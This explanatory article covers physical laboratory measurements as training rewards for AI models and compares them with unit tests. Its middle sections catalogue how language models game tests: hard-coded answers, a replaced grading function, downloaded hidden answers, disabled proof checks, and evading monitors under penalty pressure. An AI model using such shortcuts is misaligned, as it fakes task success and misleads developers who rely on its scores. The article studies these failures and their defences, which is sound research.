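# Physical measurements as a training reward for AI models, compared with unit tests and other signals that are hard to game

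## What is a physical reward, and how does it fit into training?

A physical reward is a training score for an AI model, based on a measurement of something that happened in the physical world. Suppose a laboratory wants a certain ceramic compound. A language model writes a recipe that specifies the starting powders, their proportions, and the heating temperature and time. A robot weighs and mixes the powders and puts them in a furnace. An X-ray diffractometer then records the angles at which crystals in the product scatter X-rays, and analysis software uses these to estimate that 70 per cent of the product is the desired compound. The computers training the model use that figure to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that recipes like this one become more likely.

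Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a co-founder of the American company Periodic Labs, said in an October 2025 interview, reissued as Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, that a robot at the level of the coffee-making one in San Francisco's airport could do the mixing and load the furnace. The company had not yet built the laboratory he was describing. AI companies already train language models on scores from software tests and mathematical answers. Physical rewards attract interest because people hope that measurements will cover questions no program can check, and that a model will find it harder to earn a high score for bad work.

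### Reinforcement learning for a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program builds an answer by drawing one token after another according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, something scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

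The model in training is called the policy because it chooses the outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In the ceramic case, it is everything the model writes between the request and the finished recipe. A verifier checks the attempt and returns a number, the reward. The verifier may be a program, a proof checker, or a diffractometer together with the software that interprets its pattern. An update then changes the model's weights. No one shows the model a correct recipe, which distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce examples that people have written.

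A reward of 70 means little by itself, since it may be a poor result for an easy compound and a triumph for a hard one. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, has the policy attempt the same task several times and grades each attempt against the others. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Take four recipes whose products contain 0, 0, 10 and 70 per cent of the right compound. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation about 29, so the advantages are −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and +1.72. The update pushes up the probability of the tokens in the fourth recipe and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the other three, each in proportion to its advantage. The third recipe loses ground even though it made some of the compound,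 because the group contained a much better one.

This arithmetic causes two problems for laboratory work. If all four syntheses fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (the software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero) and the policy learns nothing from the group, however much furnace time it used. Dividing by σ also puts small and large differences in reward on the same scale. Four equally good recipes whose readings differ only because of instrument noise therefore still receive advantages of ordinary size, and the policy learns from that noise.

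The update also distinguishes a physical reward from a laboratory result that a model only receives as information. In *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, Buntz (2026) describes a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed batches of protein-making reactions, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the data went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch. Six rounds covered 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard test protein by 40 per cent. The loop Buntz describes has no step that changes GPT-5's weights, so a fresh copy of the model would start without anything learned in the six rounds.

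### From human preference to measurement

Liam Fedus, the other co-founder of Periodic Labs, helped create ChatGPT and later led post-training at OpenAI, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable product. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he describes how the rewards changed during that time. For the first ChatGPT, people chose which of two answers to the same prompt they preferred. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout, which is far more scores than people can supply, so OpenAI trained a second network, a reward model, on those choices. The policy then trained on the reward model's scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

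The reward model favoured friendly, helpful-looking answers, and as a result early versions of ChatGPT were weak at mathematics. Fedus says the reward model had no sense of "is this mathematically correct or not?" He made the same point a year later on another podcast, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). He said that reward models of this kind encode style, intent and form but are insensitive to whether the mathematics, code or facts are right.

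Programs were the next source of rewards. If the prompt is "What is 2 plus 2?", a few lines of code can check whether the model answered 4, and can apply the same check to a million answers, however persuasively they are worded. For software, the usual check is a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected result. Training on automatic checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Fedus credits the success of coding agents to RLVR and to letting models compute for longer when they answer. His interviewer, Brendan Foody, added that the code-hosting site GitHub already held a huge stock of unit tests, and that most sciences have nothing comparable. A compiler can't determine whether a new alloy will crack at high temperature. Fedus and Cubuk propose replacing the mathematics grader with an experiment, and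 Fedus calls the result a "physical reward function".

All of these scores are proxy rewards, which means that training uses them in place of the outcome people want. For example, a company might train on predicted preferences when it wants helpful answers, or on passed tests when it wants working software. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the intended outcome.

机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026) describes how researchers asked Google's Co-Scientist system to design an agent that would answer medical questions well, and let it revise the design against a benchmark score. The early scoring did not penalise long answers enough, and Co-Scientist soon arrived at designs that wrote very long ones. The score rose sharply with no matching gain in medical quality. Much of the advantage disappeared once the researchers added a penalty for length. On the corrected score, the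 agent beat six leading models. But when three practising doctors judged answers to 106 questions blind, their ratings showed a statistically significant improvement over the unmodified Gemini 3.1 Pro on only one of nine criteria. Co-Scientist was rewriting an agent's design, not training a network, but training puts the same kind of pressure on a score.

A purity reading is also a proxy. The laboratory may want the ceramic for a battery, and a pure powder can still make a bad battery.

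### The case for grounded rewards

The general argument for rewards of this type comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner. The essay distinguishes "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges whether a proposed action is good before anyone has tried it, from "grounded" rewards, which measure the action's consequences. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, rather than approving the recipe on paper.

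Silver and Sutton mainly argue that prejudgement limits performance. A policy that trains on an expert's opinion earns reward only for ideas the expert already recognises as good, so it cannot learn a better strategy that the expert undervalues. They add that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human-written data that could still improve a strong model. If both points hold, further progress needs signals other than human opinion. Silver and Sutton list more than twenty candidates, including exam results, crop yields, energy consumption, profit and likes.

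The last two examples show that grounding and resistance to gaming are separate properties. A count of likes records a real event in the world, but it is still easy to inflate. Silver and Sutton propose an adaptive reward, in which a neural network combines several signals into one number to suit the user's goal and adjusts the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. That may work, but it brings back a learned component and human feedback, which grounding was supposed to make less important. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed and that learning from experience will increase some safety risks.

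"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses only digital evidence. One of its two main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose language models learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning. Even the reward the paper suggests for discovering a stronger material is tensile strength or stiffness computed by a simulator, not measured on a physical sample. Extending the approach from proofs to physical materials is therefore a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

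*The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports on a panel where the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer argued that reinforcement learning works well when a system can run many experiments quickly and almost for free, as in the board game Go. Experiments on a physical system, he said, always take time and money, and some mistakes are very expensive. Another panellist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, gave the example of the magnets that steer protons at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where one wrong move during learning would melt the beam pipe. Silver, also on the panel, agreed that the method belongs where mistakes are small. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, similarly contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

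Periodic Labs launched on 30 September 2025 with $300 million of investment to turn this idea into a business. In the launch statement, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, the founders said they aimed to build an "AI scientist" and automated laboratories for it to operate. Fedus described the training plan in the interview: "Nature is our RL environment in our setting." He gave three reasons for owning a laboratory. First, published data are noisy. An engineer at the company found that reported values of a single physical property spanned many orders of magnitude, and a model trained on those values can at best reproduce that spread. Second, scientists seldom publish failures, so a model trained on papers learns almost entirely from successes. Third, science proceeds by repeated attempts, and a system has to be able to run experiments to make them.

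These are good arguments for collecting measurements, but they do not show that training on measurements works. Cubuk's remark that the laboratory signal is "hard to hack" was a prediction about a system the company had not yet built. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model trained further on the company's laboratory data to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. 机器之心 describes the benchmark results as the company's own and so far unconfirmed.

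Investors have put the case more strongly. Anjney Midha, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led the investment in Periodic Labs, writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* (2025) that when a system predicts a material's properties and then makes the material, "you know definitively whether you were right". Google's furnace experiments, which 机器之心 also covers, give reason to doubt the word "definitively". When the researchers tried to repeat their synthesis of one layered material, only 11.5 per cent of the runs succeeded, mainly because poor seals let in oxygen. After they cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, the rate rose to 68 per cent. A training system that scored the early runs would have penalized good recipes because the seals leaked. Brian Zhan, a partner at Striker Venture Partners, makes a broader claim in the abstract of his conference talk, *The RL Environment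 Land Grab*. He calls training environments made by people "gameable by construction" and says the durable signal comes from the world itself. He offers this as a premise for deciding what to fund, without experimental evidence.

### Four kinds of physical signal

The phrase "feedback from reality" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one does not apply to the others.

In a live measurement, the rollout triggers an experiment and the result becomes the reward, as with the ceramic recipe. This suits design tasks, where the model proposes something and a laboratory makes and measures it. Nobody can look up the result of an untried recipe, so each reward takes laboratory time.

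A stored measurement from a past experiment can serve as an answer key. The model predicts the experiment's result, and a program compares the prediction with the measurement. This task runs as fast as a mathematics grader but covers only experiments that someone has already done. Google's researchers used this kind of comparison to test Co-Scientist, but not to train it. They gave the system images of bacterial colonies grown at some concentrations of a chemical, had it predict the colonies at concentrations in between, and checked the predictions against unpublished laboratory results. The predicted colonies did not differ significantly from the real ones on three of four measures of shape, but they were too regular on the fourth, roundness.

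A learned predictor is a model fitted to past measurements that estimates what a new one would show. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a company that uses such a predictor to screen billions of compositions. Its laboratory can make and characterise a little over 25 alloys a day, and it feeds the results back into the predictor. Rewarding a policy with predictions is appealing because a predictor can assess far more materials than a laboratory can measure. But the policy would then be training against a neural network's estimate, as in RLHF, and the estimate is least reliable for materials unlike any in the data.

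A simulator calculates a property from physical equations, usually simplified ones, without measuring the proposed material. Periodic Labs gives its models quantum-mechanical simulations as a tool, and Fedus says the company uses experiments to correct simulations that prove deficient.

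## How do language models game unit tests?

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts numbers in ascending order, and three unit tests grade it, each with one fixed input and its stored answer.

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [5, 5, 1] | [1, 5, 5] |
| [9, 4] | [4, 9] |

A correct sorting function passes all three tests. So does a function that doesn't sort but stores the expected output for each test input, such as [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2]. Given any other list, it returns nothing useful. The verifier compares only the three outputs, which are identical for both functions, so both get the same reward.

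Suppose the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and the policy makes four attempts. One attempt sorts correctly and one is the lookup table. The other two sort the numbers but drop repeats, so they fail the second test. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the lookup table as strongly as the correct function, and it discourages two attempts that were nearly right. A fourth test of the same kind wouldn't prevent this, because the lookup table could pass it with one more line.

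When an honest solution is hard to find, a model can earn more reward by gaming the tests, and training can then settle on that strategy. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten runs that differed only in their random seed. In seven of them, at least 90 per cent of the programs ended up passing the visible tests while fewer than 2 per cent passed the full set. Two other runs collapsed and passed nothing.

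### What models do to pass

The lookup table is an example of special-casing, where code recognises the test inputs and handles them differently from everything else. In a less blatant version, the code guesses the answer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, in a folder that also held most of the tests and the script that ran them. Some of the agents' programs solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed value for large ones, because that value was usually right. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, submitted shortcuts of this general type on 20.7 per cent of the problems with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues class these shortcuts as misaligned behaviour but do not call them reward hacking, since a partial solution may be an honest best effort.

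Some models change the tests or the code that runs them. The crudest method is to edit an expected value or delete a failing test. A subtler method is to leave the test file alone and redefine equality, so that the program's output counts as equal to whatever the test expects. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier models can do, describes OpenAI's o3 replacing a grading function with one that always reported a perfect score. In other cases, o3 tampered with the timing of its programs.

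A model can also find the expected answer in its environment. In one of METR's tasks, the scorer computed the right answer before it ran o3's program, and the program found that answer and returned it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists cases from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, in which agents exploited the version history of the code they were supposed to fix.

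Copied answers can be correct, which makes them hard to catch by checking outputs. One task in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) required a model to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by copying precomputed results from a file beside the log. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify which records in a telecoms database referred to the same entity. It downloaded the hidden answers from a public website, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. An agent in another run of the same task did the work honestly and received the same reward.

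### How often it happens

Cheating is hard to count when a high score may come from either a clever solution or a trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering tests to contradict the written task, so that a model can pass only by violating the task. The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, a test appears twice with different expected answers, which no ordinary function can satisfy. The instructions were to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that looked wrong.

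Zhong and colleagues screened out faulty alterations to the SWE-bench tests by running the altered tests against the original human fix and an empty one, then discarding any task that either fix passed. That left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version, alongside 103 from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. These figures measure how often the model cheats when cheating is the only way to pass, so they don't estimate how often it cheats on ordinary work.

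METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, including all 21 runs of one task. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly different software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs. METR suggests that o3 cheated more often on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" every time.

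The evidence on whether models cheat more on harder tasks is mixed. Thaman tested 13 models on standard and harder versions of the same tasks, with the same shortcuts available in both, and every model cheated more on the harder versions. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy. The two results may be compatible. In Thaman's tasks, extra difficulty makes honest work less attractive relative to cheating. Honest work never succeeds in ImpossibleBench, so difficulty doesn't change that comparison, and a complicated codebase can make cheating harder too.

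None of these evaluations changed a model's weights, so they can only suggest what earlier training taught the models. The most direct evidence is Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models share an architecture and the same initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. This supports a link between reinforcement learning and cheating, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the models' later training differed in other ways too.

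By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil METR's estimate of a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) treated runs in which it cheated.

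| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that carry the most information, so the interval is very wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

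### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail good code, which in training penalises the behaviour the developer wants. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, in 2024, after three software engineers had independently checked each problem to exclude such tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second inspection of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one.

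A review of 138 benchmark tasks found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task never specified. One task was to make a diagram tool read type information, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description left out. One original code change had fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one, so models fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two. The other 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

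OpenAI chose to re-examine problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, not counting any faulty ones among the problems nobody re-examined.

Tests like these also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then probed models from three companies and found that each could reproduce either the human fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. If a developer trained on such a task, the model would be rewarded for a memorised solution but not for an honest one.

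OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the full set), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests were too weak to detect an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

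Much of this happens because programmers on GitHub write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the benchmark leaves out. They don't intend the tests to define every acceptable solution. The tests therefore need a lot of repair before anyone trains a model on them.

Over-strict tests also encourage gaming, because when a test requires an arbitrary answer, copying that answer may be the only way to pass. Nine of the problems in EvilGenie had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the task. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded test answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two. Across the 145 sound problems, the counts were one, three and zero. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large.

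### Repairs and what gets past them

Hiding the tests prevents a model from copying answers from them. In ImpossibleBench, this brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably because visible tests help explain what the code should do.

Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem and found that no program with hard-coded answers passed the hidden tests on a sound problem. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, because the hidden tests came from the same limited collection as the visible ones. A few programs that took no shortcuts failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore does not treat passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as proof of hacking, and has a monitor look for copied values in the code. Whether a failure comes from hacking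 or from an ordinary mistake matters less for training, since a wrong program should get no reward in either case.

Randomly generated inputs are harder to game. For the sorting task, a test program could draw ten whole numbers between 1 and 100 and compare the output of the model's function with that of a trusted sorting function. There are 100¹⁰ possible lists, far too many for a lookup table. But many tasks have no trusted solution, so the verifier must check properties of the output instead. If a sorting verifier checked only that the numbers ascend, a function could pass by always returning an empty list. Whoever writes the verifier must also think to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

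Thaman tested a set of fixes that included randomised intermediate results, checks on each step, stricter grading rules and less access to files. Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of cases, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Of the individual measures, stricter grading rules and reduced file access contributed most to the improvement. Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

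Isolation protects the test runner from tampering by the model. In the simplest version, the model can read the tests, but any edits it makes to them do not count. Zhong and colleagues found this especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It does not prevent special-casing or redefined equality. A stronger measure is to run the tests in a separate environment that the model cannot reach, which Zheng and colleagues found removes most of the structural routes to a false score. But the agent that downloaded the telecoms answers did so even though its verifier was isolated. In another of their cases, a model asked to prove a theorem submitted a file that switched off part of the proof checker. None of the six isolation methods they examined helps when the tests check the wrong thing.

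Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. METR ran o3 20 times per prompt on the task where it cheated most. The model planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when told "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer intended. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 per cent, but o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time under the strictest prompt. That prompt gave models the option to stop and explain which test was wrong. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let models end the attempt by asking for human help. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Offering this way out suits an assistant better than a training run, where a model rewarded for giving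 up might learn to give up on hard problems.

A second reviewer, usually another language model, can read the code as well as its score. Reviewers did well on EvilGenie's short programs, where GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the sound problems, although the test set contained only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour. In ImpossibleBench, Claude reviewers caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. One cheating model escaped detection by describing its change as "backward compatibility". Reading the model's reasoning also has limited value, since Thaman found an explicit rationale for the shortcut in only 72 per cent of cheating episodes.

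METR advises against relying on reward penalties for detected cheating, because they apply only to cheating that the reviewer notices and so favour cheating that it misses. It cites experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, and by Chen and colleagues, as evidence that models under strong training pressure learn to evade a monitor instead of reliably giving up cheating. METR suggests using the reviewer to find weaknesses in the scoring code, then fixing them.

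*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses three language-model agents to find and fix loopholes in a benchmark's verifier. One tries to pass without solving the task, another patches the verifier against any exploit that worked, and a third confirms that a legitimate solution still passes, so that the patches don't make the tests too strict. On KernelBench, a benchmark with known loopholes in its checks, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7's attacks fell from 61 per cent to zero.

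## Which reward signals are hard to game, and why?

The many tricks models use to pass unit tests without doing the task fall into four types, and the same four apply to any reward signal.

A policy can satisfy the specification as written without serving its purpose, as when a laboratory asks for a pure powder and gets one that is useless in a battery. It can exploit the verifier's errors, so that work that doesn't meet the specification scores well. The lookup table did this when the task was to sort any list but the tests covered only three lists. A policy can also alter the scoring path, meaning any step between the outcome and the recorded reward, as o3 did when it replaced a grading function. In a laboratory, that path includes the sample, the instrument, the analysis software and the log. Finally, a policy can obtain the answer in advance, like the agent that downloaded the telecoms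 records.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines reward hacking with a similar list: altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers, and exploiting gaps between the task and its checks. It counts an attempt only when the agent's commands show intent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) likewise separates deliberate exploitation from unearned passes that a weak verifier let through. The distinction matters little for training because the update reinforces both.

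### Why stronger optimisation selects for error

Write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an attempt and X is the error in scoring it. Choosing attempts with a high U favours those with a high V, but also those with a high X. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the split when V and X are independent and both follow a bell curve:

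E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The left side is the average true value of attempts that score u. Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

If the true purities of a policy's recipes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, true purity accounts for 100/125, or 0.8, of the variance in scores. A recipe that scores 20 points above average is then typically 16 points purer than average, and the other 4 points are error. Once training has made almost every recipe good, true purities might vary by only 2 points while the errors are as large as before. The fraction then drops to 4/29, or 0.14, so only 1.4 points of a 10-point lead typically reflect purity. As the policy improves, error makes up more of the score differences that training rewards.

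How much a measurement error harms training depends on whether it is random or systematic. Random errors vary between measurements of the same recipe, so they cancel out over many updates and only slow learning. A systematic error shifts the result the same way every time. If something in the recipe causes that error, the policy can learn to produce the cause.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with a consistent flaw in the verifier, using a task where the true reward could be computed exactly. In the task, a set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action in each of 124,416 situations, and the model being trained has to explain a decision by citing the features of the situation that led to it. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant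 ones. After 150 training steps, this verifier's average score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Random errors weakened learning but did not lead the model to add irrelevant features. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

Another verifier checked only whether the policy named the right decision. Nearly every rollout did, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. A reward therefore has to separate good attempts from bad ones as well as resist gaming. The faulty "enough features" check did damage in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why. They used small models (about four billion parameters) and a narrow task.

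Very large errors in the reward cause a separate problem. Developers often penalise a policy for drifting far from the model it started as, hoping that the score stays reliable nearby. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. A policy can then get an enormous average score by producing huge errors in a tiny fraction of its outputs, while staying close to the original model and doing no better at the real task. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of how well the policy does the real task, relaxing the penalty lets real performance keep improving. The reward models examined in the paper looked mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents the failure. Purity cannot exceed 100 per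 cent, but a reward for strength or conductivity would need an artificial cap to stop one absurd reading from dominating the average.

The verifier's scores alone cannot be used to measure how much of a rising reward is error. Suppose a verifier accepts 50 per cent of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so that 45 per cent of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 60 per cent, but three-tenths of those are wrong, so the reward has risen while the share of correct answers has fallen to 42 per cent. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, a complete record of training looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so no monitor that relies on this record can tell the difference. Someone has to audit a sample of accepted answers by other means, which in a laboratory could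 mean measuring the same powder with a different technique.

### How researchers define reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For example, suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. Switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic would raise its proxy reward, even though fewer rooms would get cleaned.

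Under this standard, if a policy may behave in any way, including at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. Almost all practical rewards, including physical measurements, fail this standard, so it doesn't distinguish safer signals from less safe ones.

Gao and colleagues studied how the failure develops. Because human ratings were too expensive, they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The true score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Under the formula above, true value never falls as the score rises, so independent, bell-shaped error alone can't explain the fall. They think the main cause was that the policies had begun producing outputs unlike those the reward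 models were trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition around this breakdown. They start from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy:

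J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here J is the average reward a policy earns, R is the true reward, π is the optimised policy and π_base is the base policy. The first condition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. The second excludes policies that improve on the base policy but are not optimal.

One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars are meant to shorten everyone's commute, with average speed as the proxy reward. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck. Its true reward, negative total commuting time, was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. Penalising the policy for reaching situations that are rare in ordinary traffic prevented this and cut commuting time to about half the base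 policy's.

That remedy fits scientific discovery poorly, because a laboratory searching for new materials wants recipes unlike the familiar ones. The definition does suggest a useful test for any reward, which is how well it still tracks the goal when a policy does things nobody anticipated when choosing the reward.

### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people write both a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Style and confidence don't affect the result, and a proof must cover every case the theorem mentions, so none is left untested. The check is also fast. The system that Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* processes a piece of Lean code in about 0.2 seconds once the mathematical library is loaded.

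A model that can edit the proof file can cheat by weakening the theorem, adding an axiom that assumes the result, or leaving in the keyword "sorry", which marks a step as unproved. Ganguly and colleagues therefore freeze the theorem, reject any file that contains "sorry", and allow only listed axioms. A separate program, Lean's *Comparator*, makes the final check and, according to its documentation, can also run the proof through a second kernel. A correct proof is still correct if the model copied it, although the model may learn little from copying.

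Proof checkers have bugs. Lean's release notes of 22 July (2026) describe one that let a malicious program, running in the same process as the kernel, make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. A researcher had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was not vulnerable. Three days later, another researcher published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, relied on a different kernel bug. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean marking a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Its report, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), says the flaw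 affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

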